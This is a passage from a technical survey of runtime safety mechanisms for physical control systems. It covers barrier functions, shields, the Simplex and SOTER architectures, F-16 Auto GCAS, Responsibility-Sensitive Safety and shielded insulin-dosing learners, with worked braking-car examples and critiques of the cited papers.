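The recoverable set is exactly the set where h ≥ 0. Hsu and colleagues connect this to the safety game through a version of the backward computation for continuous quantities, which assigns each state the smallest margin that the best control can secure against the worst disturbance. Where this value function is smooth, it is a valid barrier function. For the car, both methods give the same h because no control does better than full braking.

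Let u be the deceleration, at most b, with negative values for accelerating. The distance changes at rate −v and the speed at rate −u, so

$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v\,u}{b} = -v\left(1 - \frac{u}{b}\right).$$

Full braking gives ḣ = 0, and anything less makes h fall. The barrier condition becomes

$$u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right).$$

With b = 5 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second, a car at 20 m/s may coast at 80 m from the obstacle. At 60 m it has to brake with at least 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m with the full 5 m/s². A filter that switches to full braking at the edge of the recoverable set would not act until 40 m. Hsu and colleagues note that such switching can make the controls chatter when the main controller keeps driving the system towards the edge. The barrier filter is smoother but intervenes sooner. A larger γ makes it behave more like the switching filter. With γ = 2 per second, the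 car may coast until it is 50 m from the obstacle.

Ames and colleagues also mention that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the set, the same filter drives it back in. This doesn't work for the braking car, because outside the set the condition would require h to rise, and the strongest possible braking only holds it constant. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 38 m from the obstacle, has h = −2. Full braking keeps h at −2, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

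### Why a distance threshold needs the highest speed

The curve d = v²/(2b) depends on two variables. A monitor that reads only the distance has to replace it with a single number θ, which is sound only if a car at any possible speed can stop within θ. The lowest sound threshold is therefore

$$\theta = \frac{v_{\max}^2}{2b}.$$

With v_max = 20 m/s, this gives a threshold of 40 m. The table compares it with 22.5 m, the exact threshold for a car at 15 m/s.

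| Speed when braking starts | Distance needed | With θ = 40 m | With θ = 22.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | Stops 37.5 m short | Stops 20 m short |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | Stops 30 m short | Stops 12.5 m short |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | Stops 17.5 m short | Stops at the obstacle |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | Stops at the obstacle | Hits it at 13.2 m/s |

With the sound threshold, a driver can't park beside the obstacle even at walking pace. The lower threshold is much more pleasant and passes every test at up to 15 m/s, but it loses the guarantee for a car at up to 20 m/s. No choice of θ avoids this trade-off, because a monitor without a speed reading applies the same threshold to slow and fast cars.

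The threshold is also safe only if the car stays within the assumed speed limit. If the car reaches 25 m/s, it needs 62.5 m to stop, so with a threshold of 40 m it hits the obstacle at 15 m/s. An engineer can make the 22.5 m threshold sound by limiting the car to 15 m/s, or keep the higher speed and add a speed sensor.

A rule that reads the speed can still brake earlier than necessary if it uses the speed crudely. A common choice in car-following is a minimum time gap, h = d − τv, where the required distance τv grows in proportion to speed. For a stationary obstacle, full braking keeps this h from falling at the boundary only if τ ≥ v/b. For speeds up to 20 m/s this requires τ = 4 s, which puts the boundary at 80 m for the fastest car, twice its stopping distance. *Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports the same effect in a cruise-control simulation, where a linear barrier made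 the vehicle start braking before it was necessary. A two-second gap would still be adequate as a trigger for full braking, since the stopping distance v²/(2b) never exceeds 2v at these speeds. But it isn't a valid barrier, because the braking car crosses the boundary on its way to a safe stop.

When the obstacle is another car, the worst case has to include that car's behaviour. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can and that the follower responds with full braking. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the follower can brake at 5 m/s². The front car stops after 25 m and the follower after 40 m, so the gap must be at least 15 m even if the follower reacts instantly. If the designer had assumed equal brakes, the calculated gap would have been zero.

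### The cost of solving the game

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, since the backward search follows each transition only once. But each new variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. If a model divides the distance to one obstacle into 200 steps of half a metre and the speed into 40 steps of half a metre per second, it has 8,000 states. Adding the same two variables for a second vehicle raises this to 64 million, and adding them for a third raises it to 512 billion.

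Continuous methods also scale poorly. Hsu and colleagues say that computing the largest safe set on a numerical grid is practical only up to about six continuous variables. A barrier function avoids the grid while the system runs, but someone has to find a valid one first, and Hsu and colleagues say the existing methods for finding one work only for restricted classes of systems. Neural networks can approximate the value function in higher dimensions, but the resulting filter has no guarantee without a separate proof.

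The hardware shields require additional computation because they track sets of possible states. The running time in Bloem and colleagues' theorem contains the factor 2^{2|R|}, where |R| is the number of states needed to express the safety rules. This factor is 256 for four states and about a trillion for twenty. But the running time doesn't depend on the size of the circuit, so a shield for a few simple rules can protect a circuit far too large to verify.

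In reinforcement learning, too, engineers reduce the computation mainly by leaving out every feature that has no bearing on safety. A delivery drone's destination, for example, matters to the learner but not to collision avoidance. Könighofer and colleagues say that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may demand far more. A year later, Pranger and Könighofer describe their tool as restricted to small state spaces because it stores every state individually. They plan to move to symbolic methods, which represent large groups of states by formulas. The two statements are compatible if the billions refer to the full environment and the shield is computed from a much smaller part of it.

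Another approach, used in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), is to divide the model into submodels, compute their shields in parallel and pass information between them. This helps most when the submodels interact little. If one vehicle's safe actions depend on the exact position of all the others, the model can't be divided much.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) computes shields for continuous systems by dividing the state space into cells and solving a game on them. A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe. For example, in the cell with distances from 38 to 40 m and speeds from 19 to 20 m/s, a car at 40 m and 19 m/s needs only 36.1 m to stop, but one at 38 m and 20 m/s cannot stop in time, so the shield has to exclude the whole cell. Smaller cells exclude fewer safe states but take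 more memory, because halving their width in n dimensions multiplies their number by 2ⁿ. The tool therefore compresses the finished shield into a decision tree, a sequence of simple comparisons that takes much less memory.

Compression reduces the storage a shield needs, and the tool also reduces the work of synthesis by using simulations to approximate which cells can follow which. This weakens the third step of the induction, which needs every possible successor to lie in the winning region, because a simulation checks only the successors it produces. An engineer who wants the full guarantee must verify the finished shield separately. The underlying problem also remains, and *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) still names the explosion in the number of states as the usual obstacle for methods that divide the state space into pieces.

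## The backup controller and the rule for switching to it

One controller that engineers can verify is enough to keep a system safe, provided that the system switches to it in time. Solving a safety game does more than safety requires, because it finds every safe action for every state.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha described this form of runtime assurance, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The monitor, called the *decision module*, switches between the untrusted main controller and the verified backup. The backup keeps the system inside a known region of states, but usually runs it less efficiently than the main controller would.

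*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the classical rule, which is to switch if the system could leave that region within the next update period. The region depends on the backup, not the main controller. A weak backup has a small region, so the decision module has to interrupt even a good main controller often.

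"Within the next update period" is difficult to apply because the decision module and the backup are programs that run at intervals. Some time therefore passes between the moment a switch becomes necessary and the backup's first command.

### SOTER's conditions

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework for robots around Simplex and proved a theorem that takes these intervals into account. Their test case is a drone that patrols a city. The programmer supplies two sets of states: a safe set S, which the drone must never leave, and a smaller set H, in which the main controller may have control back. Let Δ be the time between two runs of the decision module. Reach(X, c, t) stands for all the states that the system can get to within time t from any state in X under controller c, and an asterisk in place of c means that the controller may do anything at all.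 The theorem has these conditions:

- P1: The decision module runs once every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often. Both write to the same outputs.
- P2a: Under the backup, a system that is in S stays in S forever, so Reach(S, backup, ∞) ⊆ S.
- P2b: From every state in S, the backup brings the system into H after some finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- P3: From H, no sequence of actions can leave S within two periods, so Reach(H, \*, 2Δ) ⊆ S.

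At each run, the decision module looks at the current state s. If the backup is in control and s is in H, the main controller gets control back. If the main controller is in control, the decision module switches to the backup when

$$\text{Reach}(s, *, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq S,$$

that is, when some action could take the system out of S within two periods. Otherwise nothing changes.

The braking car shows why the rule looks two periods ahead. Let S be its recoverable set, the states with distance at least v²/(2b), and let Δ be 0.1 s. At its top speed of 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop. In the worst case, the main controller keeps driving at that speed and uses up 4 m in two periods, so the decision module switches to the backup below 44 m. Suppose the car is at 44.1 m at one check, and the main controller stays in charge. By the next check the car is at 42.1 m, and the module switches.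 Even if the backup takes a full period to start, braking begins at 40.1 m, just above the 40 m needed.

With a look-ahead of one period, the limit would be 42 m. A check at 42.1 m would leave the main controller in charge. The next check, at 40.1 m, would trigger the switch, but braking might not start until 38.1 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 4.4 m/s.

Desai and colleagues assume nothing about the main controller's code, but they need to know every output it could produce, because they compute the worst case over all those outputs. If the engineer believes that the car can accelerate at 3 m/s² at most, but it can reach 5 m/s², the check is wrong at low speeds. They also assume that obstacles stand still in known places, that there is no wind, and that the drone's estimate of its state is accurate within known bounds.

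The programmer chooses Δ. In one example declaration, the main controller runs every 10 ms, the backup every 60 ms and the decision module every 150 ms, so the check looks 0.3 s ahead. A longer decision period moves the switching boundary further from the obstacles, so the slower backup flies more of the route.

### The proof by cases

The proof tracks a statement that is slightly stronger than "the system is in S". While the backup is in control, the state is in S. While the main controller is in control, no action could take the system out of S within the next Δ. Desai and colleagues show that if this statement is true at the start, it remains true. At each run of the decision module there are four possibilities:

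1. The backup is in control and keeps it. By P2a the system stays in S.
2. The backup hands over to the main controller. The state is then in H, so by P3 no action can leave S for 2Δ. By P1 the next check comes within Δ, and at that point there is still at least Δ to spare.
3. The main controller keeps control. The check has just shown that no action can leave S for 2Δ, so the same reasoning applies.
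4. The decision module switches to the backup. The statement was true up to this check, so the system cannot leave S for another Δ, whatever the main controller's last command was. By P1 the backup runs within that time, and from then on P2a applies.

One of the two periods covers the wait for the next check, and the other covers the wait for the backup. The argument doesn't use P2b, which only ensures that control eventually returns to the main controller.

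A second theorem lets engineers combine several such modules in one robot, as long as no two write to the same output. The drone has three modules, one for planning the path, one for following it without hitting anything, and one for the battery.

### A safe set from which the drone cannot land

In the battery module, the backup is a verified planner that lands the drone from wherever it is. Desai and colleagues define the safe set S as every state with a charge b above zero, and H as every state with a charge above 85%. P2a is false for this safe set, although they state that the module satisfies the conditions. For example, a drone hovering at full height with 1% charge is in S, but if the backup takes over there, the battery runs out during the descent. The drone then leaves S and falls.

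Oddly, the switching test in the same module is sound. It hands control to the backup when

$$b - c^* < T_{\max},$$

where c\* is the most charge that any command could use in 2Δ, and T_max is the charge needed to land from the drone's greatest height. Suppose that c\* is 2% and T_max is 10%. The module then lands the drone when the charge falls below 12%. The general rule, applied literally to "b above zero", would wait until the charge was down to 2%, and the drone would crash.

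The repair is to change the safe set. Let L(x) be the most charge that the backup could need to land from state x, with L = 0 on the ground, and define

$$S' = \{\, (x, b) : b \ge L(x) \,\}.$$

While the backup lands the drone, the charge still needed falls by at least as much as the charge used, so b never falls below L(x) and P2a holds. A landed drone counts as safe whatever its charge. The simpler set "b is at least T_max" also fails, because a drone that starts to land with exactly 10% drops below 10% at once, even though it reaches the ground safely.

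The module's existing test is strict enough for S'. If b − c\* is at least T_max, then two periods later the drone still has at least T_max left, which is enough to land from any height it can have reached. The code was therefore correct, but the theorem covers it only once someone corrects the definition. P2b also needs the assumption that someone recharges the drone after it lands, because its charge can't otherwise get back above 85%.

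The path-following module may have the same problem. Its safe set is the region that no obstacle occupies. Taken literally, this includes a drone flying at full speed toward a wall a centimetre away, which no backup controller can keep from crashing. The definition works only if it also accounts for the drone's speed, or if the engineer enlarges the obstacles on the map to allow for its momentum.

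Phan and colleagues had avoided this mistake a year earlier with a ground rover that has to recharge at power stations. They begin with "the battery is never empty" and replace it with the stricter requirement that the rover always has enough charge to get back to the last station it passed. The rover has no map, so its backup retraces the outward path. The decision module switches when

$$B \le E_{\text{step}} + E_{\text{back}} + E_{\text{turn}} + (1+\epsilon)\,E_{\text{out}}.$$

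Here B is the charge, E_step is the most energy the rover can use before the next check, E_back is the energy needed to undo that last step, E_turn is the energy needed to turn round, and E_out is the energy used since leaving the station. The factor 1 + ε allows for a return trip that uses more energy than the outward one.

In Phan and colleagues' simulation, the backup controller took over with 29.07 of 100 units of charge left, and the rover reached the station with 0.07. They rightly see this as a sign that the switching condition is tight. They had set ε to zero because the simulated rover makes no steering or measurement errors. If the return trip had used 0.25% more energy than expected, the rover would have been stranded, so a real rover would need a larger ε and would have to turn back sooner.

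### Thirty-four crashes

Desai and colleagues then stress-tested the complete software in simulation. The drone flew about 1,500 km between randomly generated points over 104 hours. By their count, a backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the decision module detected the failure and switched to the backup controller, but the operating system did not run the backup in time for the drone to recover. This means 24% of the switches failed if these crashes are in addition to the 109 takeovers, or 31% if the 109 include them.

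P1 failed because the backup did not always run at least once every Δ. The fourth case of the proof then no longer holds, because the second of the two periods passes without any braking. The experiments used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which can keep a program waiting while others use the processor. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would avoid these crashes, and they leave that to future work. This seems likely to help, since such systems are designed to bound this kind of delay. But the bound depends on each program's worst-case running time, which the engineer also has to establish.

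The paper concludes from the stress test that safety is ensured while the main controllers fly more than 96% of the time. The safety claim is hard to accept for the system tested, but the performance figures are more credible. On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds with the unsafe main controller alone, 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 seconds with the two combined.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it. A worse main controller causes more takeovers, and on this drone about a quarter or more of the takeovers ended in a crash.

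Even with enough processor time, a backup may be unavailable because it depends on another controller. On Phan and colleagues' rover, the backup for mission planning sends the rover back to a power station and relies on the navigation software to get it there within a fixed energy budget. Only the navigation software's backup controller guarantees this, so when the planner switches to its backup, a hard-wired signal between the two decision modules makes navigation switch too. SOTER has no such coordination, though Desai and colleagues mention it as a direction for later work.

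More recent work measures the delay. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that its decision module takes 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, under a tenth of the control period. A condition like P1 depends on the worst case, which here is nearly 150 times the average. The measurements also don't prove an upper bound, since a longer delay may not have occurred yet.

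### A backup in service: the F-16

Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system that saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, follows the same pattern with a human as the main controller. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, and the US Air Force has flown it since late 2014. The backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

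The switching rule depends on predicting a collision with the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software makes this prediction from precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and an onboard digital terrain map, and the system commands the manoeuvre at the last instant if a collision is imminent.

A fixed minimum altitude would be a poor substitute, for the same reason that a fixed distance is a poor threshold for the car. A jet that holds 400 knots and pulls 5 g loses about 140 m of height while levelling out from a 30-degree dive, and about 510 m from a 60-degree dive. It loses even more height if it has to roll upright first. An altitude limit high enough for the steep dive would keep interrupting pilots who fly low on purpose.

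The protection assumes that the terrain data include whatever the aircraft might hit, that the navigation is accurate, and that the aircraft can perform the manoeuvre. Unlike the drone's protection, it also assumes that no pilot cancels a necessary recovery, because pilots can override the system.

The most recent count, at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved, comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced that Israel's F-16s will get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's undated product page gives the same figures, so they may not be recent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives the government's lower figures of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will soon fit the system to its Super Hornet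 and Growler jets.

These counts include only successes, so they do not show how often the system failed to prevent a crash. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. AFRL therefore does not claim that the system prevents every such crash.

The ASTM International standard F3269 sets out this architecture for aircraft more generally. In outline, it requires a safety monitor that checks predefined limits and a switch that passes control from the complex function to a recovery function when necessary. The developer must assure these parts to the level required for the hazard, and can then use a complex function that would not meet that level by itself.

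### Handing control back

A backup that never gives up control is safe but wasteful, but giving it up too readily can cause repeated switching between the two controllers. Suppose the braking car has stopped 2 m short of the obstacle and can accelerate at 3 m/s². With Δ at 0.1 s, even the worst command uses up only about 10 cm of the car's margin in two periods, so P3 allows the main controller to take over again immediately. If the main controller keeps choosing to accelerate, the car reaches a little over 2 m/s before the backup brakes again. The car stops closer to the obstacle, and the cycle repeats. Every stop is safe, but the repeated acceleration and braking would make the ride unpleasant.

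P3 prevents only the fastest oscillation, because it guarantees the main controller just one period before the next possible switch. For their drone, Desai and colleagues chose the largest H that P3 allows, so the main controller loses and regains control at the same boundary. They acknowledge that a large H increases the chance of frequent switching.

The car has the opposite problem if it stops exactly at the obstacle. Any acceleration would then cause a collision, so this state can't be in H, and a backup that only brakes can't move the car out of it. The car stays safe but can't leave, so P2a holds and P2b fails. To move the car away, the backup would need to be able to reverse.

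*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) separates the two boundaries using a barrier function h. Let λ be the most h can fall in one time step from the current state. The backup takes over when h < λ, and the main controller regains control only when h > mλ, where m > 1. According to the paper, the takeover rule then cannot trigger again for at least m steps. The rule looks one step ahead, while SOTER looks two, because the decision module and controllers all run at the same instant. A larger m makes switching rarer but leaves the backup in control for longer. A car stopped 2 metres from the obstacle might never get far enough away for the main controller to regain control.

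Another option is to wait for a fixed time before handing control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They ran 1,190,700 simulations of the backup from different starting positions on random paths. In the region where the backup always recovered, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. They set the takeover threshold 0.05 m lower, at 0.631 m, because the robot can move up to 0.05 m in one control period. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so the backup keeps control for at least that long.

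They then tested the system with a main controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. Alone, it strayed up to 2.753 m from a square track. With the backup, the largest deviation was 0.936 m, which is within the 1 m limit but well above the 0.681 m they expected from the simulations. Jäger and colleagues blame the track's sharp turns, which the simulations had not covered. P2a requires the backup to work from every state in the safe set under all the conditions that can occur, and over a million samples did not establish that. The robot stayed within its limit only because of the extra 0.3 m of leeway. The long wait also reduced the average speed from 0.805 to 0.500 m/s, roughly the speed limit of the backup.

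Some designs blend the two controllers' commands instead of switching, giving the backup more weight as danger grows. This makes control smoother, but the blended command can be worse than either command alone. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. Jäger and colleagues (2026) reject blending partly because conflicting commands can cancel out and partly because blending is hard to verify.

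That paper replaces the fixed wait with a test of the robot's state. Jäger and colleagues have proved that each backup controller pulls the robot towards the path when its sideways distance and heading error lie within a small ellipse around zero. The main controller regains control once the robot is well inside this ellipse, at a fraction α of its size measure. The gap between α and 1 reduces repeated switching between controllers at the edge. This test does not make the main controller stable, so the system must still check every command that controller proposes after the handover.

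The same design carries several backups, for example a slow one and a fast one. Before each command from the main controller takes effect, the decision module predicts the next state and checks whether any backup could recover from it. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, the last backup to qualify takes over, since the robot is still in a state that this backup can handle. During a recovery, control may pass only to a backup with a shorter worst-case recovery time. Because there are finitely many backups, this switching must end, so control can't oscillate among them.

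Several backups allow the main controller more freedom than one, because a command has to pass the check for only one of them. Jäger and colleagues also give the controller more freedom by computing a separate safe region in advance for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the decision module combines only the regions for the bends ahead, so a robot on a gentle curve doesn't have to brake early as if a hairpin were coming. The decision module needs data on the path's curvature for the whole time that a recovery could take, and it has no certified region for bends outside the range that the engineers analysed.

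## States and conditions the model leaves out

*State-space coverage* is the extent to which the model behind a proof includes the states and conditions that occur in operation. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, for example, strayed further from its path than expected from over a million simulations of its backup, because the simulated paths had no turns as sharp as those on the test track. Coverage can fall short in four ways: a missing variable, a wrong parameter, an abstraction that is too coarse, or a state that the sensors cannot reveal.

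### Four gaps

The braking car's model includes its speed and its distance to the obstacle, but not the slope of the road. On flat road, the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity reduces this to about 4 m/s², so a car at 20 m/s needs about 50 m to stop instead of 40 m. If it starts braking at the 40 m threshold, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

A model can also include the right variable with the wrong value. On a wet road the brakes may manage only 2.5 m/s². The car then needs 20²/(2 · 2.5) = 80 m, and if it starts braking at 40 m it hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. The proof for 40 m contains no mistake, but one of its premises is now false. Even small errors in this parameter are costly. If the engineer assumes a deceleration b and the road allows only b′, a car that starts braking exactly at v²/(2b) reaches the obstacle at

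$$v_{\text{impact}} = v\sqrt{1 - \frac{b'}{b}}.$$

With a shortfall of 10%, the car still has 32% of its speed at impact. A shortfall of 1% leaves it with 10%.

An abstraction is too coarse if it groups together states that differ in safety. In the six-state game, a slow car near the obstacle always stops in time if it brakes. Suppose "near" means up to 40 m away and "slow" means up to 10 m/s. A car 3 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s is then near and slow, but it needs 10 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 8.4 m/s. The algorithm solved the game correctly, but the game's braking rule is false for this car.

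Even a complete and accurate model does not identify which state the system is currently in. If the camera cannot distinguish a wet road from one covered in thin, clear ice, the shield has to treat every wet road as icy, just as the inspection rover had to react to every rust stain.

### A formal rule for following distance

In 2017, researchers at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for self-driving cars. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each rule pairs a condition with a proper response. The car can check the condition from current measurements alone, and if the condition holds, the response keeps the car safe from then on. The paper also states that ensuring future safety is impossible without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

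For following another car, the rule sets a minimum gap. The rear car has speed v_r and the front car v_f. For a response time ρ the rear car may still be accelerating at a, after which it brakes with at least b_r. The front car brakes with at most b_f. The gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that this formula compares only the places where the two cars stop and leaves out what happens during the manoeuvre. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for one second before braking at 8 m/s². The rear car stops after 45 m and the front car after 50 m, so the formula allows an initial gap of zero. But during the first second the front car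 slows to 16 m/s and the gap shrinks by 2 m, and it shrinks by another 2 m before the two speeds are equal. If the initial gap is below 4 m, the cars collide before they reach their calculated stopping places. Koopman and colleagues add the missing condition that the rear car must stay behind the front car at every moment.

The corrected formula still needs values for b_r and b_f. Koopman and colleagues calculate the gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). They assume a response time of half a second, a rear car accelerating at 0.3 g (g is 9.81 m/s²), and a front car braking at up to 1 g.

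| Least braking of the rear car | Minimum gap |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 695.3 m |

A car that always kept the last of these distances would be safe in all four conditions, but few people would want to ride in it. A rigorous proof also needs an assumption about the front car's tyres, because most vehicles cannot brake harder than 1 g, but some tyre materials have a friction coefficient above 1. Without any limit on the front car's braking, b_f, the first gap in the table grows from 40.5 m to 72.4 m, the gap needed if the front car stops instantly.

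Friction is only one influence on b_r. A tyre's grip also depends on the force pressing it onto the road, which a slope reduces. In a bend, steering and braking share the same grip. If the tyres can supply 5 m/s² in total and the car takes a bend of radius 100 m at 20 m/s, turning uses 4 m/s² and leaves √(5² − 4²) = 3 m/s² for braking.

Measurement adds uncertainty. A weather service may report the average condition of a road, but braking depends on the few patches that the tyres touch. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on cleared tyre tracks while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Filtering many readings reduces sensor noise, but a run of bad readings could still cause a crash. Reducing the probability of such a crash to below one in a billion per hour could take more readings than a fast-moving car has time to collect.

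Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "icy hill", and proving a separate safe distance for each. While the car drives, a selection mechanism estimates which region applies. Each proof is exact within its region, so the only uncertainty is whether the mechanism has chosen the right one. They acknowledge that this might look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but argue that the selection can use prior knowledge. For example, the mechanism can switch to an icy region before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if no sensor has detected ice. They leave the mathematics of the selection to future work, so the approach does not yet include a proof that the mechanism will choose correctly.

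### When the readings are wrong

In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched nose-down near Learmonth in Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which was sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a spike occurred, the flight control computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The designers had not allowed for another spike being present just as that interval ended, and the computers accepted it as a real reading. They then pushed the nose down to correct a steep angle that did not exist. This would have been the right command if the angle had been real, so a proof about the control logic that assumed the processed angle was true would not have revealed the fault.

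Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) describes a similar incident on a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005. The air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart algorithm assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions.

Goodloe, in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, reports from work on monitors at NASA that closed hardware or trade secrets can make the data a monitor needs unobservable. Engineers then have to add sensors or rewrite the rule to use data they do have. In Goodloe's experience, this is often a significant obstacle and sometimes stops progress altogether.

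### Nine unfamiliar patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a diabetes simulator to test whether safety learned on one patient carries over to others. A program recommends insulin doses and meals at five-minute steps. It should keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and values below 70 are more acutely dangerous than values above 180. Patients differ in how strongly insulin acts on them and how fast they absorb food. The program cannot observe these differences directly, only their effects on glucose.

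The simulator contains 30 virtual patients, with ten each of children, adolescents and adults. Kwon and colleagues trained eight learning algorithms, all designed to respect safety limits, on one patient from each age group, separately for type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one. They then ran the trained algorithms for seven simulated days on the other nine patients in each group. Seven of the algorithms had kept their training patients in the target range 83% to 89% of the time, but kept the new patients there only 74% to 78% of the time. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed on its training patients.

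Two kinds of shield then tried to close this gap. The rule-based shield imitates the safety functions of commercial insulin pumps and applies the same limits to everyone:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it forces the patient to take carbohydrates and blocks insulin doses.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks insulin doses.
- Above 250 mg/dL, it forces a dose, provided that less than 2 units of earlier insulin are still active.

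The predictive shield forecasts glucose two hours ahead with a learned model that adapts to each patient's recent data, and it discourages actions that are forecast to take glucose outside a safe band. The table shows the results for two of the algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, on new patients with type 1 diabetes. The risk index is a clinical score, and lower is better.

| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Events below 70 | Events above 180 | Risk index |
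| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO, none | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that fixed rules fail under such a shift between patients, which is mostly right for overall control. The rule-based shield can set off an oscillation in which a forced dose lowers glucose too far, the low glucose triggers forced carbohydrates, and glucose rises sharply again. But if the only goal is to prevent glucose below 70, the fixed rules beat the predictive shield for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes. In the paper's own type 1 results, high events rose slightly for four of the eight algorithms under the predictive shield, which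 contradicts Kwon and colleagues' statement that this shield reduces both low and high events for every algorithm.

Neither shield comes close to guaranteeing that glucose never reaches the failure limit of 70. The fixed rule triggers at 70, so the rescue starts only once the failure has happened. The rule at 100 acts earlier, but it only blocks new insulin, and insulin already under the skin keeps lowering glucose. How far glucose falls depends on the patient, and the rule has no variable for that.

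The predictive shield does have a theorem. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, then any permitted action keeps true glucose at or above 70 throughout those two hours with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because if a forecast is above 70 + ε and at most ε too high, the true value is at least 70.

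Kwon and colleagues use a threshold of 80, so ε is 10 mg/dL. They justify this margin as about twice the model's typical prediction error of 4.4 mg/dL. But in a separate test on unseen data, the average error was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, and above 10 mg/dL in five of the nine combinations of age and diabetes type. Unless nearly all of those errors were underestimates, the theorem's premise fails in these groups for any small α.

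The tested shield also differs from the one in the theorem. It makes a flagged action less likely without forbidding it. With the mildest penalty in the main experiments, an action the program would have chosen 99% of the time still has a 40% chance of being chosen after the shield flags it. The shield also skips the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80, because the check had led to repeated unnecessary corrections in that range. The improvement in the table is real within the simulator, but it is an experimental result that the theorem does little to support. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

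### Wider models and runtime checks

The oldest remedy for an uncertain model is *over-approximation*, which means including more behaviour than the real system shows. If the car's model allows any deceleration from 2.5 to 5 m/s², the threshold becomes 80 m and the proof covers both wet and dry roads, so the engineer doesn't need to know how often it rains. The proof still assumes that the true deceleration lies within that range. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car would need 200 m to stop. Koopman and colleagues warn against choosing a "worst" case that is only probably the worst, because this hides the problem.

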